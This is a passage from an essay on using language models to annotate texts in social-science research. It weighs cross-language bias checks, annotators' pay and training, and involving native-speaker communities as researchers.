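The lowest level of checking is much better than none and could reveal a model that fails completely in one language, but it cannot show whether the model misreads one group somewhat more often than another. If labels in two languages truly matched 70 per cent of the time, a sample of 20 would often give a match rate anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent. Zaghouani has not tested the scheme in a full study. A journal that accepted the lowest level from poorer teams would accept weaker evidence about the people those teams study.

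Sharing the labels would spread the cost. Zaghouani recommends that researchers form groups to pool their language skills and maintain shared annotated collections. These collections could help them train coders, choose a model and write a codebook, but each project would still need to label some of its own texts.

### Pay, credit and the people who label

Cheaper annotation means less paid work for the students and crowd workers who used to do it. Hartmann argues that student assistants also lose training, since labelling texts is one way they learn to do research. Morin and Marttinen Larsson think junior scholars are among those who benefit most from automation. Hartmann replies that this may be true of those who lead their own projects, but not of the assistants whose work disappears. Both sides are arguing from experience, and Hartmann's experiment measured accuracy and cost but did not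 track careers.

The experiment did show that annotators can contribute more than labels. The instructions told them to treat "everyone" and "no one" as plural, although another rule implied that such words were generic. Many people chose "generic", and their comments helped Hartmann find the contradiction and revise the categories. The models tended to follow the instructions as written. Counting the "generic" answers as correct raised the average score of the better annotators only from 78.5 to 79.7 per cent. The contradiction therefore hardly affected the results, but it could have mattered a great deal in a study that depended on those words.

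Hakimi and colleagues credit models with sparing people the unpleasant work of reading hate speech. Checking for bias limits this benefit, because someone who knows the targeted group still has to read a sample. Hartmann suggests leaving the easy texts to models and the difficult ones to people. Fewer people would then do the work, but each would see a larger share of ambiguous or upsetting texts. If they were still paid the old rate per text, they would earn less per hour, so researchers should pay by the hour.

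Zaghouani wants native speakers to take part as researchers, not just as annotators. They would help choose the questions and define the categories, as members of the Masakhane project do in developing language technology for African languages. They would get credit for this work, which a model applying a finished codebook cannot do. Their involvement could also prevent errors that can't be corrected later, such as a category that makes no sense in their community.

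The case for such participation also rests mostly on argument rather than evidence so far, and participation has practical limits. In a small community, an annotator may recognise the person who gave an interview, which threatens confidentiality. A few members also cannot speak for everyone, and those with the education and free time to join may differ from their neighbours. A team could measure what participation adds by asking community members and outside experts to revise the same codebook separately, then counting how many of the community's texts receive different labels under the two versions.
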